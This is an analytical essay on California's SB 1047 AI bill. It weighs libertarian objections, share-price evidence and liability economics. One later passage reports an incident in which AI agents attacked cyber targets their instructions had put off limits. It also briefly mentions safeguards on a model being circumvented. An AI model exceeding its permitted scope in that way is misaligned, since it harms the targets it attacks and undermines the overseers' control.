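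Alexander's last objection came from Richard Hanania, a conservative writer whose book *The Origins of Woke* he had discussed the week before. Hanania argues that the original Civil Rights Act was narrow and unobjectionable, and that courts and agencies gradually stretched it until it required things that nobody who voted for it had wanted. Alexander saw that the same could happen to SB 1047. He wrote that the bill could be excellent or terrible, depending on whether well-intentioned people or idiots interpreted it.

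The best answer he could find was that SB 1047 seemed better written than most laws, and clearer than the rules for medicine or aerospace. This doesn't really answer Hanania, who thinks the Civil Rights Act was well written too. Careful drafting can slow people who want to stretch a law, but Hanania argues that it doesn't stop them.

The May bill was also broader than Alexander suggested. He told his readers that it listed three kinds of very bad outcome and was "just about nukes and hacking the power grid", but it also listed other threats "of comparable severity", much like the open-ended item in the final text.

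Mowshowitz also overlooked some of the Frontier Model Division's power. He denied that it was a new regulatory agency, since it couldn't bring cases, order arrests or block a release. But the bill required developers of covered models without an exemption to implement "all covered guidance", which included the division's own guidance, and their safety protocols had to meet any further criteria the division set. Writing instructions that companies have to follow is much of what people mean by regulating. In August the legislature abolished the division and required developers only to consider official guidance, which addressed Hanania's worry better than anything Alexander had said in May.

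### How Mowshowitz read the bill

Mowshowitz read the whole bill and went through it section by section in his long *Guide to SB 1047*, which he published as thezvi in August. He quoted the important clauses, put them into ordinary English, and then shortened his own translation. He condensed the section on safety protocols several times, down to a duty to set out reasonable safety procedures in advance and then carry them out.

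He then sorted the objections into those that were false, those the amendments had made moot, and those that were real. He thought a lot of people were honestly confused. He had been told of an informal survey in which only about a quarter of people were confident that officials couldn't lower the $100 million threshold, although the final bill gave them no power to do so.

In his May article, Mowshowitz also identified two flaws in the bill. The first was a loophole that let people train an existing model further without limit and take on no duties, because the result still counted as a derivative of the original. He suggested that responsibility should pass to the new developer once the extra training used 25 percent of the original computing power or 10^26 operations, whichever was lower.

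The other flaw was in the test for whether a model made a catastrophe significantly easier to cause. The bill compared people who had the model with people who had no covered model, which would make less sense as such models became common. Mowshowitz wanted the comparison to be with people who had access to models already established as safe. The June version contained a 25 percent limit and a new comparison very close to the one he had asked for. Wiener's staff may not have gotten these ideas from him, but he had plainly understood how the bill worked.

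Close reading can't show how officials will interpret a clause in ten years, though, even if it can show whether the clause bans open models. Many libertarians object to regulation mainly because of what happens later. Mowshowitz was also an advocate by August. In his guide, he urged the legislature to pass the bill and accused Andreessen Horowitz and Meta of knowingly spreading falsehoods about it. Unlike most advocates, he did explain which beliefs would give someone a good reason to oppose it.

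Mowshowitz's opinion of another California bill, AB 3211, is evidence that he didn't just like rules for AI. Assembly member Buffy Wicks wrote it to deal with deepfakes. As Mowshowitz described the early version, it required companies of any size to watermark all AI-generated content that people might mistake for real, and to make the watermarks as hard as possible to remove. Systems already in use needed a detector that was 99 percent accurate, and large online platforms had to label everything their users posted as human or artificial. Fines could reach $1 million or 5 percent of a company's worldwide revenue.

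Mowshowitz called AB 3211 a "no-good, very bad bill" that he thought would put an end to every existing open model and do far more harm than SB 1047. On this bill he sided with Dean Ball, one of SB 1047's main free-market critics, whom he credited with raising the alarm. After Wicks narrowed the bill to images, video and audio and removed many of its labelling rules, Mowshowitz said it was vastly better but still thought it would do more harm than good. OpenAI, which had told Wiener that rules for the most advanced AI should come from the federal government, supported AB 3211.

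He objected to AB 3211 because it applied to everybody, would be expensive, and addressed deepfakes, which he didn't consider a big enough problem to justify the trouble. He liked the "reasonable care" standard in SB 1047 because it involves weighing costs against benefits. He contrasted it with nuclear power, where he said regulators demand as much safety as is achievable, regardless of cost. He applied the same cost-benefit test to both bills, though he isn't neutral about SB 1047, since he considers AI catastrophes far more likely than most people do.

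### Bets and a thin market

Alexander offered to bet that if SB 1047 passed, no big AI company would leave California, Meta would not stop releasing open models in the near term, and companies would not report spending a large percentage of their budgets on compliance, far more than they already did. Mowshowitz likewise offered to bet against anyone who thought startups would leave the state.

These were good questions, since opponents had predicted most of these things. The last of Alexander's bets would have needed more precise wording, because "a large percentage" could mean 5 percent or 50. But all of the bets depended on the bill becoming law, and Newsom vetoed it, so what companies did afterwards can't settle them. If Meta stopped publishing its best models tomorrow, we would learn nothing about what the bill would have made it do.

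Mowshowitz also used a prediction market he had set up on Manifold, where people trade on the outcome of a question and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. The price implied an 81 percent chance that, if the bill became law, a developer would be able to get the yearly audit for less than $500,000. He thought the true chance was higher, partly because traders don't like to tie up their money for a long time to earn a small profit.

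He said the market was "very lightly traded", though, so the 81 percent may have reflected only a few people's opinions. He also concluded that audits were very unlikely to cost more than 1 percent of what developers spent on computing power for training. That is a little optimistic for the smallest covered models. A $500,000 annual audit is 0.5 percent of a $100 million training run, so a developer that kept the model in use for three years would pay 1.5 percent. This is still cheap, but it excludes the staff time and delay that opponents also worried about. Because the bill was vetoed, this forecast could not be tested either.

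### The flat share prices

If SB 1047 was going to wreck the AI industry, AI stocks should have risen when Newsom vetoed it. GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill* reports that he did so on a Sunday, so US markets could first react on Monday 30 September. Alexander tested this by looking at Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft, which rose about 0.5 percent on average, roughly the same as the NASDAQ.

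Some people objected that investors had already expected the veto. Alexander replied that prediction markets had given the bill a 33 percent chance the day before, so investors should still have been somewhat relieved. If investors think a law has a probability p of taking effect and would destroy a fraction D of a company's value, the shares should trade at a discount of about p × D before the decision. A veto removes the discount, so the price should rise by about the same amount. If p is one third, the rise should be about a third of the damage investors expected from the law, and multiplying it by three gives the full amount.

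If investors had expected the law to reduce these companies' value by 30 percent, the veto should have raised their shares by about 10 percent. The shares rose only 0.5 percent, and even if the veto caused the entire rise, investors would have expected the law to reduce the companies' value by only 1.5 percent.

But share prices move every day for all sorts of reasons. AlphaQuery's *Uber Technologies, Inc. (UBER)* gives Uber's volatility in November 2025 as 0.3748, or about 37 percent a year. Dividing by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year, gives a typical daily movement of about 2.4 percent. If an AI company's shares are about as volatile, an unrelated 2.4 percent fall could have cancelled out a 2.4 percent rise caused by the veto. A rise of that size would imply that the law would have reduced the company's value by about 7 percent.

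Averaging the four companies' share movements would halve the noise if those movements were unrelated, but an expected loss of about 3.5 percent could still go undetected. For a company worth $2 trillion, that is $70 billion, enough to pay for many audits. Comparing the shares with the NASDAQ removes some of the remaining noise, but it also removes some of any effect the veto had, because Nvidia, Alphabet and Microsoft are among the largest companies in that index. If investors thought the bill had a 10 percent chance of becoming law instead of 33 percent, a loss more than three times as large could go undetected.

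Alexander expected people to doubt that a single state law could move share prices, so he gave the example of Uber. He wrote, crediting two other people, that Uber's shares rose 35 percent when California voters backed down from a crackdown on gig work. The voters did this in November 2020 by approving Proposition 22, which let Uber and Lyft keep treating their drivers as independent contractors.

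The rise was much smaller than that. Wahba (2020), in *Uber and Lyft shares soar after a California labor-protections vote*, reported that Uber was up 12 percent, to just over $40, before the market opened the next morning. Bloomberg's *Uber, Lyft Jump After Winning California Vote Over Drivers* gives a peak of 18 percent during the day. The Detroit Bureau reported that the shares were up $4.53 to $40.30 in the early afternoon, which implies a price of $35.77 before the result. PriceTargets lists a gain of more than 14 percent for the session.

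A 35 percent rise would have taken Uber to about $48. It eventually passed that price, and StatMuse's *uber stock price history 20 years* shows it closing the year at $51. But in the same weeks, the first successful trials of COVID-19 vaccines gave investors another reason to expect more people to take taxis. Even the first day's gain wasn't all due to Proposition 22, because the presidential election was held on the same day as the Proposition 22 vote and the whole market went up.

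Alexander's example still holds after the correction, but it is weaker. A 14 percent jump is still large, and it shows that California can move a big company's share price. If SB 1047 had threatened to cost the AI giants 14 percent of their value, the veto should have lifted their shares by almost 5 percent. That is about twice an ordinary day's movement for one share, and it would be even easier to notice in an average of four. Investors don't seem to have thought the bill was nearly as bad for these companies as the gig-work rules were for Uber.

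But many opponents were more worried about startups, which mostly have no publicly traded shares. Alexander answered that Nvidia sells chips to startups, so harm to them should affect its share price, and Nvidia rose less than the NASDAQ that day. But Nvidia also sells huge numbers of chips to the tech giants, which might buy more if a law shut out small companies. The giants might also become more valuable with less competition. Alexander's four share prices could therefore stay flat even if a law hurt startups and helped Alphabet.

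## Can the danger of catastrophe justify an exception to a general opposition to regulation?

A cheap, clearly written law is still a law, and someone who opposes regulation in general needs a reason to accept this one. For Musk, Alexander and Mowshowitz, the reason was the size of the disaster it might prevent. Spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Markets correct most mistakes by trial and error, and usually do so better than officials who try to prevent the mistakes in advance.
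2. Trial and error fails when a mistake does enormous harm to outsiders and nobody can undo it.
3. The most advanced AI models may cause harm of that kind.
4. Therefore, someone who opposes most regulation can consistently support a narrow rule for those models.

Suppose a farmer builds a dam above a village. If it leaks onto a neighbour's field, the neighbour sues, the farmer pays for the lost crop and repairs the dam, and other farmers learn to build better ones. Economists call the neighbour's loss an externality, a cost that falls on somebody who had no part in the decision. If the dam bursts and drowns the village, the farmer can't pay for the damage, and no payment would bring back the dead. Other farmers still learn from the failure, but only after the deaths of villagers who were never asked to accept the risk. Inspecting the dam before it is filled therefore seems much more worthwhile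 if a failure could drown the village than if it could only flood a field.

Irreversibility alone would justify far too many exceptions. Every fatal car crash is irreversible, yet many libertarians would still rather leave car safety to manufacturers, insurers and courts. The scale of the harm must also be exceptional. Musk drew this distinction in 2017 when he told the governors that car accidents hurt some people while AI might end civilisation.

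SB 1047 set its threshold much lower, at mass casualties or $500 million in damage. When opponents called these risks imaginary, Mowshowitz pointed to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty software update crashed computers around the world and seems to have cost more than $500 million. Losses on this scale do happen, but people recovered from that one, fixed the software and went to court, which is how libertarians think the world should deal with mistakes. The exception fits an engineered pandemic much better than a $500 million cyberattack, so a libertarian could accept the exception and still think the bill's threshold was too low.

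The answer also depends a good deal on how likely the harm is. Suppose a law costs a developer $1 million per model, which is 1 percent of a $100 million training run. If the harm would be $500 million, the law has to lower its probability by 0.2 percentage points per model to pay for itself. If the harm would be $1 trillion, a reduction of one in a million is enough. If the law also delays useful products, as its critics feared, and the total cost rises to $100 million per model, the required reductions become 20 percentage points and one in 10,000. Two people with identical opinions about markets can therefore disagree about the law because only one of them thinks a trillion-dollar disaster is possible.

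### Good reasons to oppose the bill, according to a supporter

Mowshowitz ended the guide he published as thezvi with three beliefs that he thought would give someone a good reason to prefer no bill:

- Future AIs won't cause or enable catastrophes that would not have happened anyway. He called this the best reason.
- Nearly all regulation, or nearly all regulation of technology, backfires, and the risks of AI aren't exceptional enough to outweigh that.
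- AI companies should go ahead even when their negligence is likely to enable a catastrophe, because the benefits are greater.

He added that someone might also think the bill would cost more and achieve less than he expected, and that he could be wrong about this.

Mowshowitz at first described the libertarian reason as opposition to regulation "on principle, no matter what". He then added the condition about exceptional risks when he explained it. The condition matters because a libertarian who would oppose the bill even if he expected AI to kill millions of people needs no opinion about AI, but any other libertarian who opposes it has made a factual judgement about AI as well as a political one.

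The belief that negligent companies should go ahead sounds monstrous partly because of how Mowshowitz worded it. Reasonable care depends on costs and benefits, so a court might well decide that releasing a model wasn't negligent if it would do far more good than harm. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases could hold a respectable version of this belief, and Tyler Cowen comes fairly close to it.

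### Two critics of regulation who disagree about AI

Dean Ball and Mowshowitz want less government involvement in many of the same areas, so comparing their views on SB 1047 is a good test of how much of the disagreement is political. Ball read the new bill in February 2024 and then attacked it in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. In *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, he argued that the bill applied the precautionary principle to all AI development, which roughly means that people have to show a new technology is safe before they may use it. Mowshowitz replied that Ball was crying wolf.

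Ball replied a week later in *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*. He admitted that he should have said the bill would outlaw new open "foundation models", the large models on which others build, rather than all new open models. But he was right that the bill required precautions before training, which Mowshowitz had denied. He quoted the clause that made developers secure the model, prepare to shut it down and implement official guidance before training, unless they had already determined that it was safe.

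Mowshowitz and Ball also disagreed about how officials would enforce the law. Mowshowitz thought critics wrongly assumed that the state enforces every law to the letter. Ball replied that if it doesn't, someone has to decide when to enforce the law, and politics often drives that decision. He also cited nuclear power, where regulators do enforce the rules as written. Better information about AI wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about government.

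But Ball himself wrote that he and Mowshowitz "disagree profoundly" about whether AI threatens humanity's existence, and that this deeper disagreement animated the one about the bill. He also observed that they largely agree about the damage regulation has done to housing and nuclear power. If their political principles had mostly determined their positions on SB 1047, those positions should have been much closer.

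Ball doesn't fit Mowshowitz's description of the libertarian who opposes almost everything. He had already argued for reporting requirements for the most advanced AI models, and for mandatory safety and reliability standards for models in specific industries.

### Ball's case for waiting

Ball made his best case in August 2024, in *SB 1047 is Amended*. He asked readers to imagine that a similar bill in 1984, the year Apple launched the Macintosh, had made computer manufacturers legally responsible for any major harm people did with their computers. Nobody knows which products that bill would have prevented, but Ball was sure that computing today would be worse.

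The comparison is somewhat unfair to SB 1047, which applied only to the most expensive models and let developers defend themselves by showing that they took reasonable care. Ball feared that courts would hold developers responsible anyway. His broader point doesn't depend on whether he was right about the courts. People could build software without permission and with little fear of lawsuits, and the industry flourished. He thought that anyone who wanted to weaken this arrangement, even slightly, should have to meet a high burden of proof.

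Ball didn't think supporters had met the standard for an exception. AI would have to become so dangerous that releasing it without extensive, government-mandated testing was wildly irresponsible. Open release might have to become too risky altogether, and Meta or another rich company would then have to ignore the danger and publish its model anyway. Ball accepted that all of this might happen, but he didn't think it described the world in 2024. "I believe public policy should react to known facts", he wrote, and he didn't think guesses, including his own, should count.

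Ball also doubted that developers could know what the bill required of them, because he thought the safety standards it relied on did not exist. People could already trick nearly every model into giving instructions for a cyberattack, depending on how precise the instructions had to be, which a court would have to decide later.

Ball explained what would change his mind on a podcast that month, The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*. He said "the fundamental question" was whether AI would make massive leaps in ability every 18 to 24 months for at least the next six years, and that he was of two minds. He had not seen the evidence for it, though he knew very smart people who believed it. He cited Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, who thought that models fit curves to their training data, with smaller and smaller gains, and would keep struggling with new situations,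 as self-driving cars had.

In *SB 1047 is Amended*, he conceded that if we did live in the dangerous world that supporters described, a law like the amended bill would be "among the lightest touch ways of mitigating foreseeable harms". He promised to update his views if new evidence appeared. A prominent critic had therefore accepted most of the exception argument and rejected mainly its claim about AI, at least for the time being.

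Waiting for known facts is risky because the first fact that everyone accepts may be a catastrophe. Mowshowitz answered that people can only respond to exponential growth too early or too late, but this doesn't show that responding too early always does less harm. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) offers a more practical answer. The federal government has for years required insurers to put a price on hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter wants it to do the same for the most severe AI risks. Such estimates can be badly wrong, but terrorism insurers still make them without waiting for a particular attack.

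Ball could reply that insurers understand what a bomb does better than what AI might do. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei granted much of this objection, though the company he runs, Anthropic, had given SB 1047 measured support. He cited the point, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs. He also cited the Collingridge dilemma: people often can't foresee what a technology will do until it is too late to manage it easily. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might one day help create biological weapons, but not exactly how the risks would appear or how best to test for them, so laws written then were at high risk of being ineffective.

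SB 1047 was one of those laws, but it was less exposed to this problem than most because it let each company write its own safety plan and revise it every year. It would also have made companies publish their test results, the kind of evidence Ball said he was waiting for. He still opposed regulating the future in advance, but he was close to accepting that requirement. The day after the veto, in *What Comes After SB 1047?*, he suggested splitting the bill into smaller ones on audits, whistleblowers and transparency, and expected serious work on any of them to produce something sensible.

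### Cowen's agnosticism

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, helped spread Ball's criticism. His blog, Marginal Revolution, linked to Ball's first essay and in April 2024 published an email from Ball, *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024). According to Mowshowitz, Cowen also warned that new regulators would go looking for things to regulate. Cowen's main reasons for doubting the danger of catastrophe, however, predate the bill.

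Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, recommended "radical agnosticism" about AI's effects. He argued that nobody can foresee them, just as nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, so every specific scenario is unlikely, including the one in which AI kills us. He thought people talk themselves into pessimism because destruction is much easier to describe than the complicated ways a society holds together. He expected history to become turbulent again with or without AI, so he thought we might as well have its benefits, and he preferred that America develop it before China.

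*Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, a post on the blog For Our Posterity, objected that Cowen had also considered recent progress in AI unpredictable, and that the people who predicted it correctly were the ones now worried about controlling AI. Being right about progress doesn't make them right about disaster, but it suggests that some forecasts deserve more weight than others. Dismissing each scenario as unlikely also ignores their combined risk. If a hundred different disasters each have a 0.1 percent chance and are independent, the chance of at least one is nearly 10 percent.

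Cowen went further in a Bloomberg column that November, republished by Advisor Perspectives (2023). He thought AI was more likely to lower the total risk to humanity than to raise it, because better science helps with pandemics, asteroids and other threats, though he admitted that there was no scientific way to measure this. He acknowledged that terrorists might use AI to make a biological weapon, but replied that they already had the internet. SB 1047 partly addressed this objection by excluding harms from information that ordinary people could find elsewhere.

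His most distinctive argument was that if AI were going to end the world, there would probably be a period beforehand when a clever investor could profit by betting against the market. But risk premiums were not especially high, and the pessimists he asked had almost never changed their investments. He repeated the challenge in 2026, and Yglesias (2026) replied in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* that the people he hears from who worry about AI mostly advise buying. They expect AI to become enormously powerful, which is good for Nvidia's shares, and they think this may also kill everyone. The first belief matters more to an investor, because investors could not collect on a bet that the world will end.

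Share prices are also a poor measure of the smaller harms the bill covers. American shares are worth more than $50 trillion, so a $500 million loss is less than a thousandth of 1 percent of their value. Investors could ignore such a loss even if it were certain.

A bigger difficulty with using Cowen's 2023 writing against SB 1047 is that he was mostly arguing against a pause. He wrote that since we aren't going to stop AI, we should work to make it safer, and he had funded some research on this himself. A developer can go ahead with AI development and still publish a safety plan. Cowen's agnosticism supports opposing the bill only if one also shares his distrust of regulators.

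### What the disputed claim looks like now

In his 2024 email to Cowen, Ball mocked the bill for referring to models that commit crimes on their own and model weights that "escape" from data centres. He called this "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law", though part of it looks much more plausible two years later.

The best evidence concerns hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it was so good at attacking software, and gave it to selected organisations to secure their systems. *Mythos and "New Sages Unrivalled"* (2026), a blog post from that month, described the model as a tool that could damage critical infrastructure and government services in every country. It predicted that two or three American companies would have such tools within six weeks, and that China would have them some time later.

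Anthropic had an interest in making its product sound powerful. But Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, which criticised how the White House responded, also says that models such as Mythos appear to have capabilities relevant to national security. This is a judgement, though, rather than a measurement of how much damage Mythos could do.

There is also evidence that AI systems will attack targets without permission. *Regulate or die!* (Honigsbaum, 2026) describes the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI disclosed and which is named after a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that their instructions had put off limits. This resembles the autonomous crimes that SB 1047 covered. But Honigsbaum reports no damage near the bill's threshold, so the incident is evidence that AI systems can act this way, but much weaker evidence of how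 much damage they can do.

The evidence on biology is more indirect. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards. To prevent people from using it to design dangerous pathogens, Anthropic made it pass biology questions to a weaker model. Anthropic evidently took the danger seriously, but the precaution doesn't show how much the model would have helped a terrorist, who would still need a laboratory and the skill to use it.

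The federal government also took the danger seriously. A column quoted by the blog New Savanna (2026) recounts that Amazon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and that the administration then used its export-control powers to forbid foreigners to use the model. Anthropic treated this as an order to shut it down. In *A Dangerous Turn in AI*, Cowen, who disclosed that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board, wrote that the model's potential danger was debatable and warned that such orders could cripple AI progress. Anthropic denied that anyone had broken the safeguards, and by November it was offering a successor, Fable 5.2, for general use.

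Cowen's opinion of regulation has hardly changed. EconoTimes' *Tyler Cowen Says AI Rules May Overreach* (2026) reports an October post in which he argued that AI can stay lightly regulated for now, since there will be decades to overregulate it later. This is a sensible reply to worries about slow, ordinary harms, but it doesn't help much if irreversible harm comes before regulation.

He has become more willing to prepare for the future in another way. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) lists him among the signatories of a July statement. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), the statement warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. It calls for guardrails and new institutions. Although the statement is about the economy rather than catastrophe, a radical agnostic shouldn't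 find it easy to sign.

Ball seems to have moved further. In a remark quoted in *AI 162*, he said many of the people he treats as bellwethers "have legitimately updated" towards taking powerful AI seriously, though he expected doubts to return if progress seemed to stall. Ball's *Biography* lists METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, among the groups he advises. He also worked in the White House, where he was the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI plan. When officials intervened over Mythos without specific legal authority, he called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime", according to Transformer. None of these remarks endorses SB 1047.

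The evidence is mixed by the test Ball set in 2024. Mythos comes close to a model that would be irresponsible to release without extensive testing. But the dangerous scenario he described also included a company that ignored the danger, and Anthropic held Mythos back. Other free-market writers still reject the premise of catastrophic danger outright. In *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Huddleston (2026) argues that there are better ways to address people's concerns than shutting down innovation.

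The argument for an exception requires only a serious chance of harm too large and permanent for trial and error. The evidence for such a risk is better than it was when Newsom vetoed the bill. Huddleston is right that the end of the world remains unproven, but the argument doesn't depend on proving it.

### Would the bill have reduced the danger?

Someone can believe all of this and still doubt that SB 1047 would have helped. Anthropic tested Mythos and restricted it without SB 1047, so the bill would have changed little in that case. It would have been more likely to matter with a careless company, because the attorney general could have asked a court to stop the company from releasing a dangerous model. Any estimate of how often that would have happened is a guess.

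The bill might have helped more by giving officials information. If the agents in the Hugging Face incident demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, OpenAI would have had to tell the attorney general within 72 hours. In the dispute over Fable, officials could have compared Anthropic's account with a published safety plan, test results and an independent audit. But a report filed after an attack can't stop it, and Mowshowitz acknowledged in 2024 that nobody knew how to make a model's safeguards hold against a determined user. He concluded that developers should test their models on the assumption that some users would get past the safeguards.

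Ball suggested on the podcast that such a law could backfire. Officials who knew less than the companies might write vague guidelines, the companies would follow them as a formality, and everyone would grow complacent until something happened that nobody had anticipated. The bill's defenders could point to its requirement for detailed, testable plans, but even these can become routine.

Some of the danger also lies outside the AI companies. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restrictions on models do little about the weak infrastructure that makes AI cyberattacks so dangerous, and may divert money from repairing it. SB 1047 would not have required water companies to update their software. It also would have done little about a Chinese developer that kept its model out of California, although its security rules might have made it harder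 for that developer to steal an American model.

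## Is liability for catastrophic harm consistent with free-market principles?

Libertarians who would rather have courts than licensing officials deal with harm are relying on liability. One argument for liability is that a company that expects to pay for accidents has an incentive to find out which of its products are dangerous, and it usually knows more about them than an official does.

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argues that the choice between liability and rules made in advance depends on who knows more about the risk, whether those responsible could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run. Knowledge and running costs favour liability for AI, because developers know far more than the state does and courts have little to do unless something goes wrong. But the other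 two factors favour regulation, because a catastrophe could easily cost more than the developer owns, and the victims of an engineered virus might never find out that an AI model had helped to make it.

### How negligence works

American law handles most accidents through negligence. Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to shut down a power grid, and a hospital sues the developer. The hospital would have to prove four things:

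1. Duty: the developer owed the hospital a duty to take care.
2. Breach: the developer failed to take precautions that a sensible company would have taken.
3. Causation: this failure helped to cause the blackout.
4. Damage: the hospital suffered a loss.

Causation would probably be the hardest element to prove, because the criminal chose to attack and might have managed it without the model. But if the aim is to prevent catastrophes, a bigger limitation is that nobody can win a negligence case until a release hurts someone, however reckless it was.

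*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) defines the best level of care as the spending x that minimises x + p(x)h, where h is the harm an accident would do and p(x) is its probability at that level of spending. Suppose a $2 million test would reduce the chance of a $500 million disaster from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. Without the test, the expected harm is $5 million. With it, the expected harm is $1 million, and the total including the test is $3 million, so a developer that skips the test is negligent. If the test cost $6 million, skipping it would be reasonable.

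The main alternative is strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. American courts mostly reserve this for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. A company that can afford to pay would buy the $2 million test under either rule. But under negligence it would owe nothing if the disaster happened anyway, so the remaining $1 million of expected harm would fall on other people. Shavell points out that companies will therefore do too much of a dangerous activity, even if they do it carefully. Under negligence, a developer would release a model that earned it $2.5 million and benefited nobody else, even though the test and the remaining expected harm would cost society $3 million.

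### What SB 1047 added to existing law

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* argued that negligence law already applied to AI developers, so SB 1047 mostly clarified what reasonable care means for the most advanced models. Mowshowitz agreed in the guide he wrote as thezvi. He thought a developer whose carelessness led to a catastrophe would probably lose in court under existing law too, and might have to pay massive punitive damages.

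The bill would have made such a case easier to bring. Victims normally have to find out after an accident what the company did and then argue about what it should have done. Under SB 1047 they could have started from the company's published protocol and compared it with its rivals' protocols. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a copy of the amended text in an archive of AI laws, lists the protocol's quality among the factors that are "relevant but not conclusive" in deciding whether the company took care.

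The state attorney general would also have had a clear legal right to sue. This matters when a cyberattack costs a million people $500 each, because few of them would hire a lawyer to recover $500.

People often confused the bill's fines with damages. A fine punishes a violation and goes to the state, while ordinary damages make up for a loss. Suppose that a developer spends just over $100 million on computing power to train a model, and that the model then causes $500 million of harm. If a court holds the developer responsible for all of it, the most it would owe, leaving out punitive damages and legal fees, is roughly:

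| | Damages | Fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It complied and took reasonable care | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| It was negligent, first violation | $500 million | $10 million | $510 million |
| It was negligent, later violation | $500 million | $30 million | $530 million |

The first fine would have added only 2 percent to what a negligent developer already owed. It was based on training costs rather than harm, so it would still have been $10 million if the model had done $500 billion of damage. Almost all of the financial deterrent came from ordinary negligence law, which libertarians mostly accept.

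People who believe in free markets have a better reason to object to the bill's clause about contracts. SB 1047 would have voided any agreement that shifted a developer's liability under the bill to someone else in exchange for using its model. A power company that uses a model to run its grid may be better placed than the developer to prevent an accident, and the two might sensibly agree that the power company will bear the risk. Supporters of free markets normally want the law to respect such agreements. The clause makes more sense when a developer puts a waiver in its terms of service and leaves the risk with customers who can't pay for the harm.

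### When the harm is bigger than the company

Liability works badly when a company can do more harm than it can pay for. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause an accident costing $100,000. He can lose only $30,000, so he takes no more care than if the accident would cost $30,000. Shavell also imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage, because the utility can lose at most $100 million.

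The same thing could happen with the $2 million test. If a developer is worth $100 million and has a 1 percent chance of causing the disaster, skipping the test saves it $2 million and exposes it to an expected loss of only $1 million. The rest of society should expect to lose much more. A $10 million fine wouldn't change the developer's incentive, because the disaster would already bankrupt it.

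The problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability, because a company that takes enough care is not liable. For a developer worth $225 million, buying the test under negligence removes an expected loss of $2.25 million, which is more than the test's $2 million price. Under strict liability, the test only reduces the chance of ruin by 0.8 percentage points. That is worth $1.8 million to the developer, so it skips the test.

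Google could easily pay for a $500 million accident, so at the bill's threshold the worry that a developer couldn't pay damages applies mainly to smaller companies. When the harm is large enough, it applies to every developer. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor who studies AI, considers a case with a million deaths. He says that no plausible insurance policy would cover the award, the company would go bankrupt, and the victims' families would never see most of the money. If a court valued each life at $10 million, the total would be $10 trillion. A company worth $500 billion would then face only 5 percent of the cost, and nobody would be left to sue if AI killed everyone.

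Liability deters least when the possible harm is greatest, which is awkward for libertarians who want courts to deal with AI catastrophes. Shavell shows why many companies won't buy insurance, even if libertarians say they should. If someone with $30,000 buys $100,000 of liability cover, 70% of the premium pays for losses he would never have borne himself.

The state could make insurance compulsory, as most American states do for drivers. Insurers would then charge reckless companies more, provided they could tell which companies were reckless. If they can't, Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, compulsory insurance may make companies less careful, because an insured company no longer has its own money at stake. SB 1047 didn't require insurance, but the published protocols and yearly audits it did require would have given insurers the sort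 of information they need.

The bill did address one way of dodging liability. If a group of companies had deliberately and unreasonably structured itself so that the company that built the model couldn't pay damages, a court could make the others pay too. Shavell recommends something similar, but this remedy only helps if the other companies have money.

He also considers direct safety rules. A company has to follow these even if it has few assets, but they are only as good as the regulator's understanding of the risk. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concludes that using liability and regulation together is generally best, because regulators know too little and injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay. This is probably the best economic argument for a law structured like SB 1047, but it doesn't answer Hanania's worry that officials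 will stretch a narrow law.

### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic tried to keep most of the bill's liability while removing most of its enforcement before harm occurs. In a letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee dated 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) said it did not support SB 1047 as written but would if the legislature made all the changes it requested. Under its proposal, developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have to publish a safety plan but could decide its contents. Before any harm, the state could act only if a company failed to write or follow its plan, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe happened and a defect in the plan had materially contributed to it, the company would share liability, even if a terrorist had misused its model.

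Much of this relied on a point Amodei also made in his 2026 essay, that regulators' knowledge is limited. Anthropic had spent months writing its own safety policy, with Amodei closely involved, and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product. Anthropic also thought deterrence should appeal to honest sceptics, who could ignore risks they didn't believe in but would bear the consequences if they were wrong.

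Anthropic did not believe the market would manage catastrophic risks, writing that private companies lacked adequate incentives to do so. It also stood to gain from its proposal, because it already had a safety policy and rivals without one would have to adopt one.

The August amendments gave Anthropic much of what it wanted, including the removal of the Frontier Model Division and limits on fines imposed before any harm occurs. But the legislature refused to drop the identity checks on cloud customers or the open-ended fourth kind of critical harm, or to extend the deadline for reporting safety incidents from 72 hours to 15 days. Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211*, estimated that Anthropic got at least 75 percent of what it asked for, weighted by importance.

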